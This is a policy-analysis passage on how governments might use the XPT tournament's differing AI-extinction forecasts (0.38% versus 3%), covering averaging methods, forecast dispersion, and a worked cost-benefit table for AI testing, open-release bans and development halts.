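Narayanan and Kapoor say that anyone who must use an XPT figure should use the superforecasters', because past research found that trained forecasters do better than subject experts. That advice looked better in 2024, before FRI's scoring found the two groups about equally accurate overall, with the experts ahead on AI. Governments therefore have no good reason to discard either group's forecasts.

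Governments could average the two groups' figures, since pooled forecasts usually beat individual ones, but the result depends on which average they use. The ordinary mean of the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI specialists' 3% is 1.69%. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product and which many forecasters prefer for small probabilities, is 1.07%. The differences are much larger when individual answers are averaged. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, a reanalysis of the XPT data, found that the highest of the usual averages was between 12 and 179 times the lowest, depending on the category of risk. The superforecasters' and AI specialists' figures differ by a factor of eight, so an analyst could change the estimate more by switching formulas than by switching groups.

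The same reanalysis found that estimates of annual extinction risk near the top of the range were at least 66,500 times those near the bottom, even after excluding the few people who answered zero, most of them superforecasters. Any average of all the answers also depends on how many people FRI happened to recruit from each group.

Reporting both figures is more honest, but people quoting the XPT often give only one. Saeri and colleagues, for example, write that "forecasters" in the tournament put extinction from AI at roughly 3%, which was the AI specialists' figure, and leave out the superforecasters' 0.38%. Even both medians don't show how much the groups overlap. A quarter of the AI specialists gave 0.25% or less, below the median superforecaster, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more. An official who sees only 0.38% and 3% may think the groups are sharply divided, when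 their forecasts form one wide range with the specialists mostly towards the top.

Future tournaments may overstate how much forecasters agree. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the XPT's medians are now public, so participants whose rewards depend on guessing other people's answers have an obvious number to copy. If the groups' forecasts are closer together in the next tournament, copying could be the reason.

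### When 0.38% and 3% lead to different policies

In a comment on Marcus's newsletter, a doctoral researcher who models AI risk recommends that officials first work out how high the probability of doom would have to be to justify a particular measure. People in policy care about this probability because a higher one would justify bigger sacrifices. Once officials know the threshold, the dispute between forecasters is often irrelevant.

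Take an invented country of 50 million people that would pay $10 million to prevent one death. Extinction would then cost it $500 trillion, counting only the people alive today. Suppose it is considering three measures, and that each would cut its risk of extinction from AI by either a tenth or a half. The measure is worth buying if

probability of extinction × share of the risk removed × loss > cost

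and the table gives the probability at which the two sides are equal. All the costs are assumptions.

| Measure | Cost | Break-even if it removes a tenth of the risk | Break-even if it removes half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing powerful AI before release | $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.004% |
| Banning open release of powerful AI | $500 billion | 1% | 0.2% |
| A long halt to AI development | $3 trillion | 6% | 1.2% |

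If each measure removes a tenth of the risk, testing is worth its cost at either figure and the halt at neither. Whether the ban is worth its cost depends on which figure the government believes. The ban would cost $500 billion and prevent $1.5 trillion of expected loss at 3%, but only $190 billion at 0.38%. If the government averages the two figures, the ban is easily worth its cost at the arithmetic mean of 1.69%, but barely at the geometric mean of 1.07%.

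If each measure removes half the risk, the ban is worthwhile at both figures, and whether the halt is worthwhile depends on which figure is right. How well a policy works therefore matters as much as which forecasters are right, and far fewer people have tried to estimate it. In the 2023 study, the median member of each side thought compulsory testing would not change the risk. A government that accepted this estimate would not adopt testing, the cheapest measure, even at the 3% figure.

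Governments probably shouldn't take forecasts of a policy's effects at face value. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an election, where a forecaster might expect a bad economy if the opposition wins, but only because a bad economy makes the opposition win. Similarly, governments may be most likely to require testing in worlds where AI has already frightened them, which would hide any good the tests did. FRI is now using Freeciv, a strategy game, to try to measure how well AI forecasters separate cause from correlation. Researchers can reload a saved position in the game, change one thing and see what follows.

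Some XPT forecasters gave low numbers because they expected regulation and fail-safes to keep AI in check. A minister who cites the low figure of 0.38% as a reason not to regulate would undermine one of the assumptions behind it. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a similar point about asteroids. The risk might be close to zero if people were certain to deflect one in time, but they would still need to build the means to do so.

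Other assumptions can matter more than the gap between the groups. If the treasury discounts future losses by 3% a year and expects any disaster to be 50 years away, the loss shrinks to less than a quarter, and the ban's break-even point rises from 1% to over 4%, which is above both groups' figures. If it instead counts people not yet born and makes the loss a thousand times larger, even the halt breaks even at 0.006% and is justified on either group's figure. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this second kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. And if the true chance of extinction from AI were the 1 in 30 million that the public gave as odds, the $10 billion testing programme would prevent less than $2 million of expected loss.

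The planner who refuses to use probabilities can still compare regrets. If AI turns out to be harmless, the halt will have wasted $3 trillion. If AI would have killed everyone and the halt would have prevented it, skipping the halt costs nearly $500 trillion. A planner who minimizes the largest possible regret would therefore choose the halt at any price up to $250 trillion, as long as extinction is one of the scenarios considered. If it is not, the planner would choose none of the three measures.

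The most useful forecasts for this government would be about the ban, such as how much harm people do with openly released models and how much of it a ban would stop. Some of these forecasts could be checked within a year or two. The government could start testing in the meantime, since by both groups' figures testing would be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk only slightly. If the risk is 0.38%, testing needs to remove only about 1/190 of it to justify its cost.
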